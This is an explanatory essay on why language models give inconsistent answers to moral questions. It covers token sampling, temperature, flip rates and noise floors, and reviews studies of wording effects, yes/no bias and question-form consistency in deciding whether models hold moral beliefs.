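# What inconsistent moral answers show about whether a language model has moral beliefs

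## How a model comes to give different moral answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes a passage, computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats until the text is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their replies this way, including their answers to moral questions such as whether to report a colleague or break a promise. The same model may call an act permissible in one conversation and wrong in the next, even though the model has not changed and the question was identical or differed only in its wording.

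*Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a paper on the moral self-consistency of language models, cites an experiment in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on trolley-style dilemmas, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The advice shifted readers' moral judgments, and the readers underestimated the effect. Such inconsistency also raises the philosophical question of whether the model has moral beliefs at all. The answer depends partly on where the variation comes from.

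### From a prompt to an answer

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes how a model assigns probabilities to tokens. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. The scores can be negative and need not add up to 1, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In the tutorial's toy example, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and softmax gives them probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent.

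The same model computes the same scores each time it runs on the same text under the same numerical conditions. Chance enters when the program chooses a token. The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into sections, one for each token and each as long as that token's probability. It then generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose section contains it, so the first token in the toy example is chosen in about 64 of 100 draws. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text.

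A setting called temperature, written T, controls how random the choice of token is. The program divides every score by T before applying softmax, so lowering T widens the differences between scores and makes the leading token more likely. In the toy example, that token's probability is 87 percent at T=0.5, 64 percent at T=1 and 45 percent at T=2. Dividing by zero is impossible, so software that offers a temperature of 0 usually takes the token with the highest score.

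At temperature 0, the same prompt should always produce the same answer, and in practice it almost always does. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 moral scenarios to five models three times each, and some verdicts changed between repeats even in models running at temperature 0. Willison (2025) reports an explanation from the company Thinking Machines, which is that providers process many users' requests in batches, and the results depend slightly on the size of the batch, which varies with how busy the service is. Many users also cannot choose the temperature. An error message that a user posted in the developers' forum thread *GPT-5 models* shows that a GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1, and OpenRouter, which relays requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

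A single answer is therefore one draw from a distribution. Researchers usually estimate that distribution by resampling, which means giving the model the identical prompt many times and counting the answers. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this at temperature 1 in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, partly because several providers did not disclose token probabilities. Where a provider does disclose them, researchers can use them instead of counting answers. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of 78 moral dilemmas, takes the distribution directly from the probabilities of the first answer token for all but one of its models.

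### When written reasoning comes first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model samples each token of that reasoning, and the verdict depends on all of them. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of a model that has to name the British head of state and begins with "The current year is". If the next token is 2021, the answer may well be Queen Elizabeth, and if it is 2024, King Charles. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, now an old model, on seven tasks and found many points at which the choice of token, sometimes just a punctuation mark, could change the final answer.

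Whole sentences can tip a decision in the same way. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, read a résumé for an IT job and decide, yes or no, whether to interview the candidate. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each résumé, then restarted the model from each sentence to see how the share of "yes" answers changed. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified made "no" much more likely. Macar and colleagues chose this model, and eight prompts with an average of 46 percent "yes", because the answers varied, so the experiment shows how a sentence can tip a decision but not how often this happens.

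Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured the size of this effect outside ethics. They sampled five pieces of reasoning from a model about the same case, such as a patient who might have kidney disease, and asked for a probability several times after each. In the two models they tested this way, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities was associated with which piece of reasoning the model had written. On moral questions, the available comparison is between answering with and without reasoning. Madur found that turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 1 to 9 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model, not far above the 0 to 7 in which repeating the question produced a disagreement.

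### An invented example

Suppose someone asks a model whether it is permissible to lie to a dying friend to spare him pain. The case and its figures are invented. When the question ends with "Is it permissible to lie?", 88 of 100 answers sampled at temperature 1 call the lie permissible. When it ends with "Would it be wrong to lie?", only 27 of 100 answers amount to "permissible". Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because a fresh set of 100 answers would typically change either count by only three or four.

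To keep the arithmetic simple, let the model answer at once, without written reasoning, and let only two answers be possible. Softmax then reduces to a short formula. If the answer that amounts to "permissible" has the score *a* and its rival the score *b*, the probability of "permissible" is exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T)). Dividing above and below by exp(a/T) gives

1 / (1 + exp(−gap/T)), where gap = a − b.

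The probability of each answer depends only on the gap between the two scores and the temperature. A gap of 2 gives the 88 percent for phrasing A, and a gap of −1 gives the 27 percent for phrasing B. The last three columns give the chance that two separate answers contradict each other, computed from the unrounded probabilities.

| Temperature | "Permissible", phrasing A | "Permissible", phrasing B | Two draws of A disagree | Two draws of B disagree | One draw of A and one of B disagree |
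|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 38% | 39% | 47% | 56% |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 21% | 39% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 12% | 4% | 21% | 87% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Further down the table, repeated answers to the same phrasing agree more often, while answers to different phrasings contradict each other more often. At a temperature near zero, the model answers "permissible" to phrasing A every time and "wrong" to phrasing B every time. Someone who tested the model only by repeating phrasing A would find it perfectly consistent.

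Variation between draws and variation between phrasings have different causes. Draws from one phrasing vary because the program picks at random from a distribution, and an engineer can suppress this variation by lowering the temperature, if the provider allows it. Answers vary between phrasings because the model computes different scores from different text. When two phrasings give opposite answers the higher score, no temperature setting makes them favour the same answer. A high temperature only hides the conflict by pulling both phrasings towards an even split.

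Scherrer and colleagues measure uncertainty and consistency separately. They measure how uncertain a model's answers are within a single form of the question, averaged over the forms, and how similar the distributions of answers are from one form to the next. They single out models that are confident within each form but inconsistent between forms, the bottom row of the table, as hard to interpret.

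*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) fits a formula of the same form to real models. Huang asked ten models whether they approved of a course of action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it, in 1.35 million trials at temperature 1. In the formula, a model has a stance on each dilemma, the framing raises or lowers that stance by a fixed amount, and another number determines how abruptly the answers switch from one side to the other. That number plays the same role as T in the lying example, but Huang estimates it from the answers rather than setting it.

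This split gives the invented model a lean of 0.5 towards "permissible", halfway between 2 and −1, and the wording moves the gap by 1.5 in either direction. The verdict reverses because the wording's effect is larger than the lean. If the lean had been 4.5, the same shift would have left gaps of 6 and 3, and both phrasings would have produced "permissible" in at least 95 draws of 100. A model with a lean close to zero is therefore prone to vary both between repeated draws and between phrasings. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a matching pattern in four real models, whose verdicts flipped more readily under a changed prompt in scenarios where repeated draws already disagreed.

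The example also shows one way such a reversal can happen. The invented model usually answers "yes" to both phrasings, in 88 of 100 draws for A and 73 of 100 for B, but "yes" means "permissible" in A and "wrong" in B. The model may be biased toward the word "yes" itself, or the two questions may differ more than they seem to.

Written reasoning complicates the arithmetic because the temperature then affects every token of the reasoning as well as the verdict. For example, in 80 of 100 draws the model might first write about the friend's pain and then answer "permissible" 97 percent of the time. In the other 20, it might first write about his right to the truth and then answer "permissible" only 52 percent of the time. The total is again 88 percent, but most of the other verdicts now follow reasoning about the right to the truth. Near temperature 0, the model would write the same reasoning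 and reach the same verdict every time. That verdict need not be the most common one at temperature 1, since the most likely token at each step can lead to a line of reasoning that appears in only a minority of draws.

### What the answers might show

There are three ways to understand the model in the example. First, it may have a belief about the lie each time it answers, but an unsafe one. An unsafe belief is roughly one that could easily have been false, and here another draw or another wording would have left the model with the opposite view. (This sense of "safe" comes from the theory of knowledge, not AI safety.) Second, it may have a credence, a degree of belief between rejection and conviction, that produces different verdicts on different occasions. The 88 percent may or may not be that credence. Third, it may have no belief on the matter, in which case the verdicts reflect only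 the wording and the draw.

A steady 88 percent on one phrasing looks much like a degree of confidence. It is harder to see how a single degree of confidence could produce 88 percent on one phrasing and 27 percent on another, unless the two phrasings are really different questions.

The choice among these readings matters a good deal to someone who thinks moral questions have true answers. If both phrasings ask the same question, at least 85 of the 200 verdicts drawn at temperature 1 are false, because 115 are "permissible" and 85 are "wrong". On the first reading, each false verdict is a mistaken belief and even the true ones are partly luck, so a user has reason not to rely on any of them. If the model has a credence, its main fault is stating without qualification what it believes only to a degree, and a user would do better to ask for a number and judge how close it comes to the truth.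 If the model has no belief, the false verdicts are not anyone's mistake, and a user who wants guidance has no opinion to defer to and can only weigh whatever reasons the text contains. Someone who thinks moral claims are neither true nor false can reject the first reading, because it requires beliefs that could easily have been false.

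## How much moral verdicts vary

Studies have found that language models change their moral verdicts in anywhere from a few percent to 78 percent of cases. These studies tested different models, altered the prompts in different ways and counted different things as a change. Some also didn't check how often the verdicts would change without any alteration to the prompt.

### Measures of variation

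The most common measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which changing the prompt changes the verdict. Researchers choose a reference verdict for each case, usually the model's most common answer to the original prompt, then change the prompt and count how many new verdicts differ from the reference.

A flip rate is evidence that wording affects verdicts only to the extent that it exceeds the noise floor, which is the rate at which verdicts change when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas and then an edited version of each, and 10 verdicts differ. If 10 verdicts also differ when the model judges the original 100 a second time, the edits had no visible effect. If only one differs, the edits probably account for about nine of the 10 changes.

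Normalized entropy measures how widely a model's answers to one unchanged prompt spread over the possible verdicts. If there are K possible verdicts and the model gives them in shares p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_K,

normalized entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K.

Normalized entropy is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when all K verdicts are equally common. For example, a model might judge a quarrel 15 times with five verdicts to choose from, blaming the other person in 12 answers and nobody in 3. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and verdicts that never occur add nothing to the sum. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50, and dividing by log 5 = 1.609 gives a normalized entropy of 0.31. A moderate value can still mean an even split between two verdicts, which gives only 0.43 when there are five to choose from.

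Scherrer and colleagues use a score called question-form consistency to measure how consistent a model's answers are across wordings. They average the answer distributions for the different forms of a question, then use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each distribution lies from that average. The score is 1 minus the mean of these divergences. With two forms and base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0, when the forms always produce opposite answers, to 1, when they produce the same distribution. The invented model that called a lie permissible in 88 percent of answers to one phrasing and 27 percent to the other scores 0.70. Scherrer and colleagues set the threshold for consistency at 0.6, so a model with an average score of 0.70 would pass even if its usual verdict reversed between phrasings.

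A model can score perfectly on all these measures and still be wrong every time. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), whose test scenarios include those of Scherrer and colleagues, treats whether a verdict changes with the order of presentation as a matter of consistency. It uses "validity" only for whether a judgment withstands the user's premises and matches a reference answer.

### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

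*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva (March 2026), is the most thorough comparison of different kinds of change. They collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was at fault. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B to choose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information. Each model judged each original post three times at temperature 0.4, and they used the majority verdict as the reference.

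A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven altered versions of every post. In three, it made a surface edit by removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the weather, or adding an irrelevant remark. In two, it changed the point of view, either to a plain first-person account without the forum's jargon or to a third-person account of "the main person". In the other six, it added a remark that might sway a judge, such as that the narrator's friends thought he had overreacted. Two human reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that all kept the central conflict, though one noted unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. The four models then judged each altered version once, producing 129,156 judgments.

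The table gives the share of verdicts that differed from the reference. The second column is the noise floor as van Nuenen and Sachdeva define it, and the third is an estimate worked out below.

| Model | Three repeats not unanimous | Estimated change on one more repeat | Surface edits | Persuasive remarks | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
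| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Surface edits flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that this is largely within the noise floor of 4 to 13 percent, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. The noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs did not all agree, while a flip is a single answer that differs from the majority. Three runs have more chances to disagree than one.

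We can estimate a comparable floor from how often a fourth run would depart from the majority of the first three. Suppose only two verdicts compete on a post, and the model gives the less common one with probability q each time, independently. The first three runs disagree with probability 3q(1−q), and the fourth departs from their majority with probability q(1−q)(1 + 4q(1−q)). The second probability divided by the first is (1 + 4q(1−q))/3, which rises from one third when q is tiny to two thirds when q is one half. With q = 0.05, for instance, three runs disagree on 14 percent of posts, but a fourth departs from the majority on only 6 percent. The comparable floor for the four models together is therefore about 3 to 5.5 percent, and surface edits seem to have changed a further 2 to 5 verdicts in 100. The whole effect could still be noise for DeepSeek, but not for GPT-4.1, whose 7.3 percent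 exceeds even the uncorrected floor.

Changing the point of view flipped 24.3 percent of verdicts, far more than any version of the floor. The third-person accounts flipped 27.3 percent and the first-person accounts 21.3 percent. In 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

The prompt changed along with the narration. For the original posts, it mentioned the forum and offered the forum's labels, such as "YTA" for "You're the Asshole". For the rewritten posts, it didn't mention the forum and offered labels such as "Main_At_Fault". These differences may account for some of the 24.3 percent, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the narration.

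The persuasive remarks flipped 10.8 percent of verdicts, sometimes in the opposite direction from the one they seemed meant to encourage. In one post, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed no one when he ended by asking whether he was wrong, but three of the four blamed him when he ended by saying he had done nothing wrong. A judge might reasonably weigh such a remark, so a flip here is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a flip after a comment about the weather.

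The flip rate also depends on how many verdicts are available. Across all eleven alterations, 12.4 percent of verdicts flipped, but only 58 percent of those flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. The others were changes such as from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is". If the only two verdicts were that the narrator was or was not to blame, the same data would give a flip rate of about 7 percent. The difference is largest for GPT-4.1, where only 28 percent of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, compared with 78 percent for Qwen.

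### Changing how the question is put

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions while keeping each post's text the same. In the standard procedure, the model gave its verdict and then explained it. In one variant, it explained first. In another, the researchers moved the standard instructions to the system prompt, a separate field where developers tell a model how to behave. Across 1,200 posts, some original and some altered, these three procedures agreed in only 67.6 percent of cases. On the 100 unaltered posts, explaining first changed 22.8 percent of the standard verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5 percent.

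A model that gives the same verdict when a prompt is repeated may still change it when the prompt is rearranged. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the four models under repetition, with three identical verdicts on 96.1 percent of posts, but moving the instructions changed 39 percent of its verdicts, the most of any model. Claude was slightly less steady under repetition, but moving the instructions changed 11 percent of its verdicts. The 39 and 11 percent figures are based on 100 posts per model, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

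Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the question is asked matters more than anything in the post, but their sampling makes this hard to judge. They chose the 1,200 posts so that GPT-4.1's first answers were split equally among four blame verdicts. In the full collection, 55.6 percent of the verdicts blamed the other person, and that verdict is by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of less stable verdicts, so its 22.8 percent is not directly comparable with the 7.5 percent for surface edits.

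When the researchers gave a model only the post and no instructions, the result differed from the standard verdict in 55 percent of cases. Much of the difference arose because the models often gave friendly advice without blaming anyone, and 21 percent of the replies contained no verdict. Another model sorted the free-text replies into the five categories. It matched one human rater on only 48 percent of a validation sample and a second on 56 percent, so some of the apparent changes in verdict are probably sorting errors.

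Written reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured procedures in 69.2 percent of cases with extended thinking on, compared with 67.8 percent without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so in 61.3 percent of cases, compared with 58.6 percent for V3, the model it builds on.

### Why other studies find far less or far more

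Madur found much steadier verdicts in a May 2026 comparison of instant and thinking modes. Madur wrote two equivalent wordings of each of ten moral scenarios and gave them to five recent model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with and without reasoning. In each mode, every model gave both wordings the same yes-or-no verdict in at least 9 of the 10 pairs. Overall, the verdicts differed in 6 of 100 comparisons.

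Ten pairs are too few to rule out much. A model that flipped on a quarter of all paraphrases would still show at most one flip in ten about 24 percent of the time. Similar results from five models make such a high rate less likely, but all five were tested on the same ten pairs, which may have been easy. Madur also points out that many of the 100 scenarios resemble textbook cases, such as the runaway trolley, that almost certainly appeared in the models' training data. Unlike someone's quarrel about a gaming chair, such a case has a usual answer, which a model may have learned well enough that rewording the case makes no difference.

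A medical study from the same month gives further evidence that plain paraphrase has little effect. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) asked three frontier models to choose between courses of action in clinical cases and reworded the phrases that expressed a value. The rewordings came in five strengths, from a fifth of the words changed to all of them. Mean flip rates stayed below 9 percent at every strength and were not statistically distinguishable from the 3 percent of decisions that changed on a simple retest. The rate rose sharply when the rewording reversed the ethical content. The flip and retest rates are comparable because the study measures both as the share of single answers that depart from the majority. The test may still have missed a real difference between 3 percent and something below 9, and that difference could easily be as large as the effect that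 surface edits seem to have had on the Reddit posts.

The answer scale can lower agreement even without rewording. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations about responsibility in healthcare cases, ten times per condition, on five- or seven-point scales. The typical model gave its most common rating in 63 to 84 percent of its answers, depending on the question. Chance would give 20 percent on the five-point scale and 14 percent on the seven-point scale, so the models were fairly consistent. But 16 to 37 percent of answers differed from the most common rating, often more than the share of Reddit verdicts that surface edits flipped. These differences include one-point changes, which would rarely change a verdict of "permissible" or "wrong".

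The 78 percent comes from *Incoherent by Design?*, which Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum published in August 2026. They tested three smaller open models, Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four scenarios. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts reflecting each of three ethical schools: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their outcomes; and virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person acting. For each scenario and school, they compared each model's three answers with one another, which gave three pairs per model.

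The highest rate belongs to one scenario under one school. A woman with dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child says that he is at the grocery store. Under the deontological prompts, 7 of 9 pairs of answers about this lie contained a contradiction. The library budget scenario produced none under the same school. Over the whole study, the individual results add up to 19 contradictory pairs in 108, or 18 percent, and 24 of the 36 combinations of model, scenario and school had no contradiction. (Two of the averages printed in the paper are higher than the rows above them imply.)

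Even the 18 percent measures logical conflicts between answers rather than reversed verdicts. Gemini-based programs and human annotators translated each answer into modal logic, a formal language for what is necessary, permissible or obligatory, and the researchers looked for conflicts between the translations. In their worked example, Llama writes in one answer that the rightness of the choice depends on motivations and consequences, and in the other that it depends on weighing honesty against unnecessary harm. The researchers score this as an inconsistency because a description in one answer corresponds to an obligation in the other. But neither answer gives a flat verdict and both present the lie as possibly justified, so a flip rate would not count this pair as a change.

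The prompts also differ in more than wording. One is about whether it is morally correct to lie to the mother in breach of a universal duty, and another is about whether it is morally correct to tell her the truth at the cost of needless harm. These are different acts, and a model could consistently call both wrong, or neither. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the results don't show how much its answers would vary if the same prompt were repeated. Model size does not obviously explain the result, since the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had 4 contradictory pairs in 36, the much larger GPT-OSS-20B had 5, and Llama had 10.

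*TrolleyBench* follows up a dilemma with clarifying and contradictory questions and scores the yes-or-no answers for contradictions and variability. According to its summary, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Small, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1-mini showed middling consistency. A follow-up question can give a model a reason to revise its answer, so the score doesn't separate inconsistency from reconsideration.

### Earlier scores and newer models

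Before flip rates became common, researchers tried to measure moral consistency with a single score. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) had a language model write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, then put the resulting 50,000 questions to 11 models. They compared the principles behind the answers rather than the verdicts. A language model turned each question and answer into a "rule of thumb", a short general principle behind the answer. A program then converted the rules into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated how similar the five rules for each original question were. The score combines their average similarity with a form of entropy, and a higher score means more consistency.

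The best model scored 0.681, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that even the leading models of the time were morally inconsistent. Two answers with the same verdict can yield different rules, so the score does not mean that 68 percent of verdicts stayed the same. The rules also don't have to match the answers closely. In the example that the researchers gave the model to imitate, the reply that a losing battle is never worth fighting becomes a rule about cowardice saving you from fights you cannot win. Each paraphrase received a new answer, so the score does not separate the effect of the wording from the ordinary variation between answers to the same wording.

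There is little evidence on models released since the middle of 2026. Huang's study of July 2026 covers Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna among its ten models. Besides asking the yes-or-no questions, Huang had every model rate a course of action and its alternative for acceptability on numerical scales, in 24 versions that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. The difference between the two ratings gives a stance between −1 and 1. Huang then calculated how much the stance varied between equivalent versions and subtracted the noise floor, which is the variation that resampling alone would produce.

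The remaining variation was between 0.10 and 0.21 on that two-point-wide scale, with a median of 0.14. The models placed the dilemmas across the whole scale, so the wording seldom mattered as much as the dilemma did. Switching Claude Opus 5 from no reasoning to maximum reasoning moved its stance on a dilemma by an average of only 0.06 and made its answers to the different versions agree more closely. Yes-or-no answers from the same ten models were far more sensitive to form. The dilemmas are 20 established cases from moral psychology, so these results may not carry over to everyday quarrels. No study of models this recent appears to have used repeated runs and altered everyday dilemmas.

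### Clear and ambiguous cases

How often verdicts flipped varied with whom they blamed. On the Reddit posts, verdicts that blamed the other person flipped in 8.9 percent of altered versions, those that blamed the narrator in 29.8 percent, those that blamed everyone in 50.6 percent, and those that blamed no one in 54.0 percent. (Elsewhere van Nuenen and Sachdeva give 30.2 percent for the last group, but they still rank it as the most fragile.) One explanation is that cases where everyone or no one is blamed are close calls. Another is that these verdicts are rare, and when an unusual verdict changes, it tends to change to the usual one, as most of the flips did.

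Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested more directly whether edits flip a model's verdict more often on posts where its verdict varied across repeated runs. They gave each model 200 randomly chosen posts, 15 times each. They computed normalized entropy from 14 of the runs and used the remaining one as the reference verdict for flips, so that no answer counted toward both entropy and flip rate. The two measures were correlated in every model, from 0.23 in GPT-4.1 to 0.49 in DeepSeek. (The abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71.) The fitted curves predict flips in 15 to 25 percent of altered versions at an entropy of about 0.05, and in 35 to 55 percent at 0.4.

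This link is partly arithmetic. When two verdicts compete on a post, an entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of roughly 65 to 35. Two runs of the unaltered post then disagree 46 percent of the time, which is in the middle of the predicted range. At an entropy of 0.05, two runs disagree only about 3 percent of the time. By this rough estimate, the alterations visibly changed verdicts on the posts where verdicts had seemed settled, but on the unsettled posts, rerunning the model could have produced most of the flips without any alteration. The alterations may still have mattered there, since a disagreement rate near one half has little room to rise. A user can take high entropy as a warning that the next answer may differ, but it is not good evidence that wording affects a model more when it is uncertain.

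The oldest of the large surveys gives clearer evidence on this question, because its ambiguity labels do not come from the answers under test. Scherrer and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 1,142 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian. They removed duplicates, then scenarios that at least two of three human annotators found ambiguous, which left 687. They added 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, in which both options have something against them, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. They gave every scenario to 28 models in six forms, combining three ways of asking the question with two orders of the options. For each form, they sampled 5 answers to the low-ambiguity scenarios and 10 to the high-ambiguity ones.

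In the clear cases, most models chose the action that the annotators preferred, with high probability. In the ambiguous cases, most were uncertain, but seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, still favored one action in most of these cases, typically by about 80 to 20. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave several of these seven models preferences that carried over to ambiguous cases.

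Variation between repeated draws rose with the ambiguity of the case, but a model's answers depended on the form of the question about as much in clear scenarios as in ambiguous ones. Three small OpenAI models of the time were confident within each form but inconsistent between forms even in the clear cases, because their answers followed the order of the options and the template of the question. Sensitivity to form therefore seemed to be a property of the model. These models are old, but in Huang's results too, the effects of form differed greatly from one model to another, and neither size nor release date predicted them.

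The models' written reasoning also suggests that some cases are inherently hard. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva searched the reasoning of three models for passages in which the model rechecked its conclusion or considered the other side. When one model did this on a post, the others did too 85 percent of the time. The three structured procedures all gave the same verdict on 37.9 percent of the posts that prompted such passages under every procedure, compared with 76.2 percent of the posts that prompted none.

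The models in Madur's study also disagreed in only a minority of cases. When they answered without reasoning, all five agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios, and their agreement on the other 21 was close to chance. Those 21 include pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, torture to find a bomb, and editing human embryos. With reasoning switched on, an average of 6.7 of the 10 pairs of models agreed on these scenarios, up from 5.4, but the increase would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Madur made. On four scenarios where all five had agreed, reasoning led one model to dissent.

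## Same question or different question

A flip rate counts any two opposite verdicts as a change, but they contradict each other only if both are judgments on the same question. If a model picks "no" because "no" comes last in the prompt, it has not judged the case. If it allows a lie to a dying friend and forbids the same lie to a stranger, it has judged two different cases, so the verdicts don't contradict each other. Someone can also accept two conflicting sentences without reasoning badly, if they don't recognise that both are about the same thing.

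### Habits of answering

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever a question states. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10 percent. Language models also show response biases, though not always the same ones as people.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 with people. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias, meaning that they favoured inaction more than the people did, when the better outcome conflicted with a moral rule. A second study, with 474 people, found the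 omission bias again. It also found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", while the people did not. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday dilemmas. In the preprint, GPT-4o was the only model that did not lean towards "no".

In an example from 404 Media, a person is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. Suppose one user in this situation asks a model whether to leave the call to help, and another asks whether to stay on the call rather than help. If the model answers "no" to both, it has advised the first user to stay and the second to leave.

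The first question alone can't distinguish a habit of saying "no" from omission bias, because "no" means staying on the call. The second question can, because staying is now the "yes" answer. Omission bias still favours staying, but a habit of saying "no" now favours leaving.

PsyPost, reporting on the study, suggests that models whose answers depend on such details may lack the coherence that sound moral reasoning requires. That reading assumes that each "no" expressed the model's judgment, which Oh and Demberg (2025) give reason to doubt. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, they found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

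### Separating judgment from habit

In July 2026, Huang tried to find out what causes the lean towards "no", using 19 dilemmas taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues and one that he adapted. When a prompt ends with "answer yes or no", the answer "no" is a particular word, the last option and the negative verdict. Repeating the prompt cannot show which of these causes the lean, because all three always occur together. Huang therefore varied them separately, in balanced pairs.

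One pair changes the verb. "Do you approve" of the act becomes "Do you oppose" it, and nothing else in the prompt changes. If a model treats the two questions as opposites and has no habit, its shares of "yes" answers add up to 100 percent. A lower total is a lean towards "no", and a higher one is a lean towards "yes". Another pair changes the order, so that half of the prompts say "yes or no" and half say "no or yes". Together, the two pairs make four questions. These shares of "yes" answers are invented:

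| Question | "Yes" comes first | "No" comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | 35% | 65% |
| Do you oppose? | 15% | 45% |

Three comparisons extract the model's stance and its habits:

- The model says "yes" in 50 percent of answers about approving and 30 percent of answers about opposing. The difference of 20 points is its stance, +0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it mildly approves of the act.
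- It says "yes" in 25 percent of answers when "yes" comes first and 55 percent when "no" does. It therefore leans towards whichever option comes last, and the effect of putting "yes" first is −0.3.
- It says "yes" in 40 percent of all answers. The shortfall from 50 percent, doubled to fit the same scale, is a lean of −0.2 towards "no" that remains once the order is balanced.

A researcher who always put "yes" first would add 35 and 15, get 50 instead of 100, and report a lean of −0.5, the sum of −0.3 from position and −0.2 from the word. Someone who asked only the top left question would conclude that the model disapproves.

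The remaining −0.2 could still come from the word "no" or from the negative verdict. To test which, Huang replaced the words with letters. Half of the prompts ask for "A" for yes and "B" for no, and the other half reverse the letters. The lean should disappear if it comes from the word, but if it comes from the verdict, the model will choose whichever letter stands for "no".

Balanced pairs also change what Braun's experiment seems to show. He asked five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts, such as whether they agreed or disagreed that a sentence was a definition. He concluded that the models lean towards "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement, because "no" was usually more common than option B had been in a neutral version of the questions. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means agreeing, which is option A, so B is the wrong baseline for those questions. In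 Braun's counts, Llama-3.3-70B answered "yes" to 38 percent of the questions about agreeing and 92 percent of those about disagreeing. That totals 130 percent, when consistent answers would total 100. The other three open models total between 120 and 128 percent, and GPT-4o totals 98. Four of the five models therefore leaned towards "yes", as acquiescent people do. Since "yes" also came first in these prompts, we can't tell from the counts whether the models favoured the word or its position.

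### What ratings showed that yes-or-no answers hid

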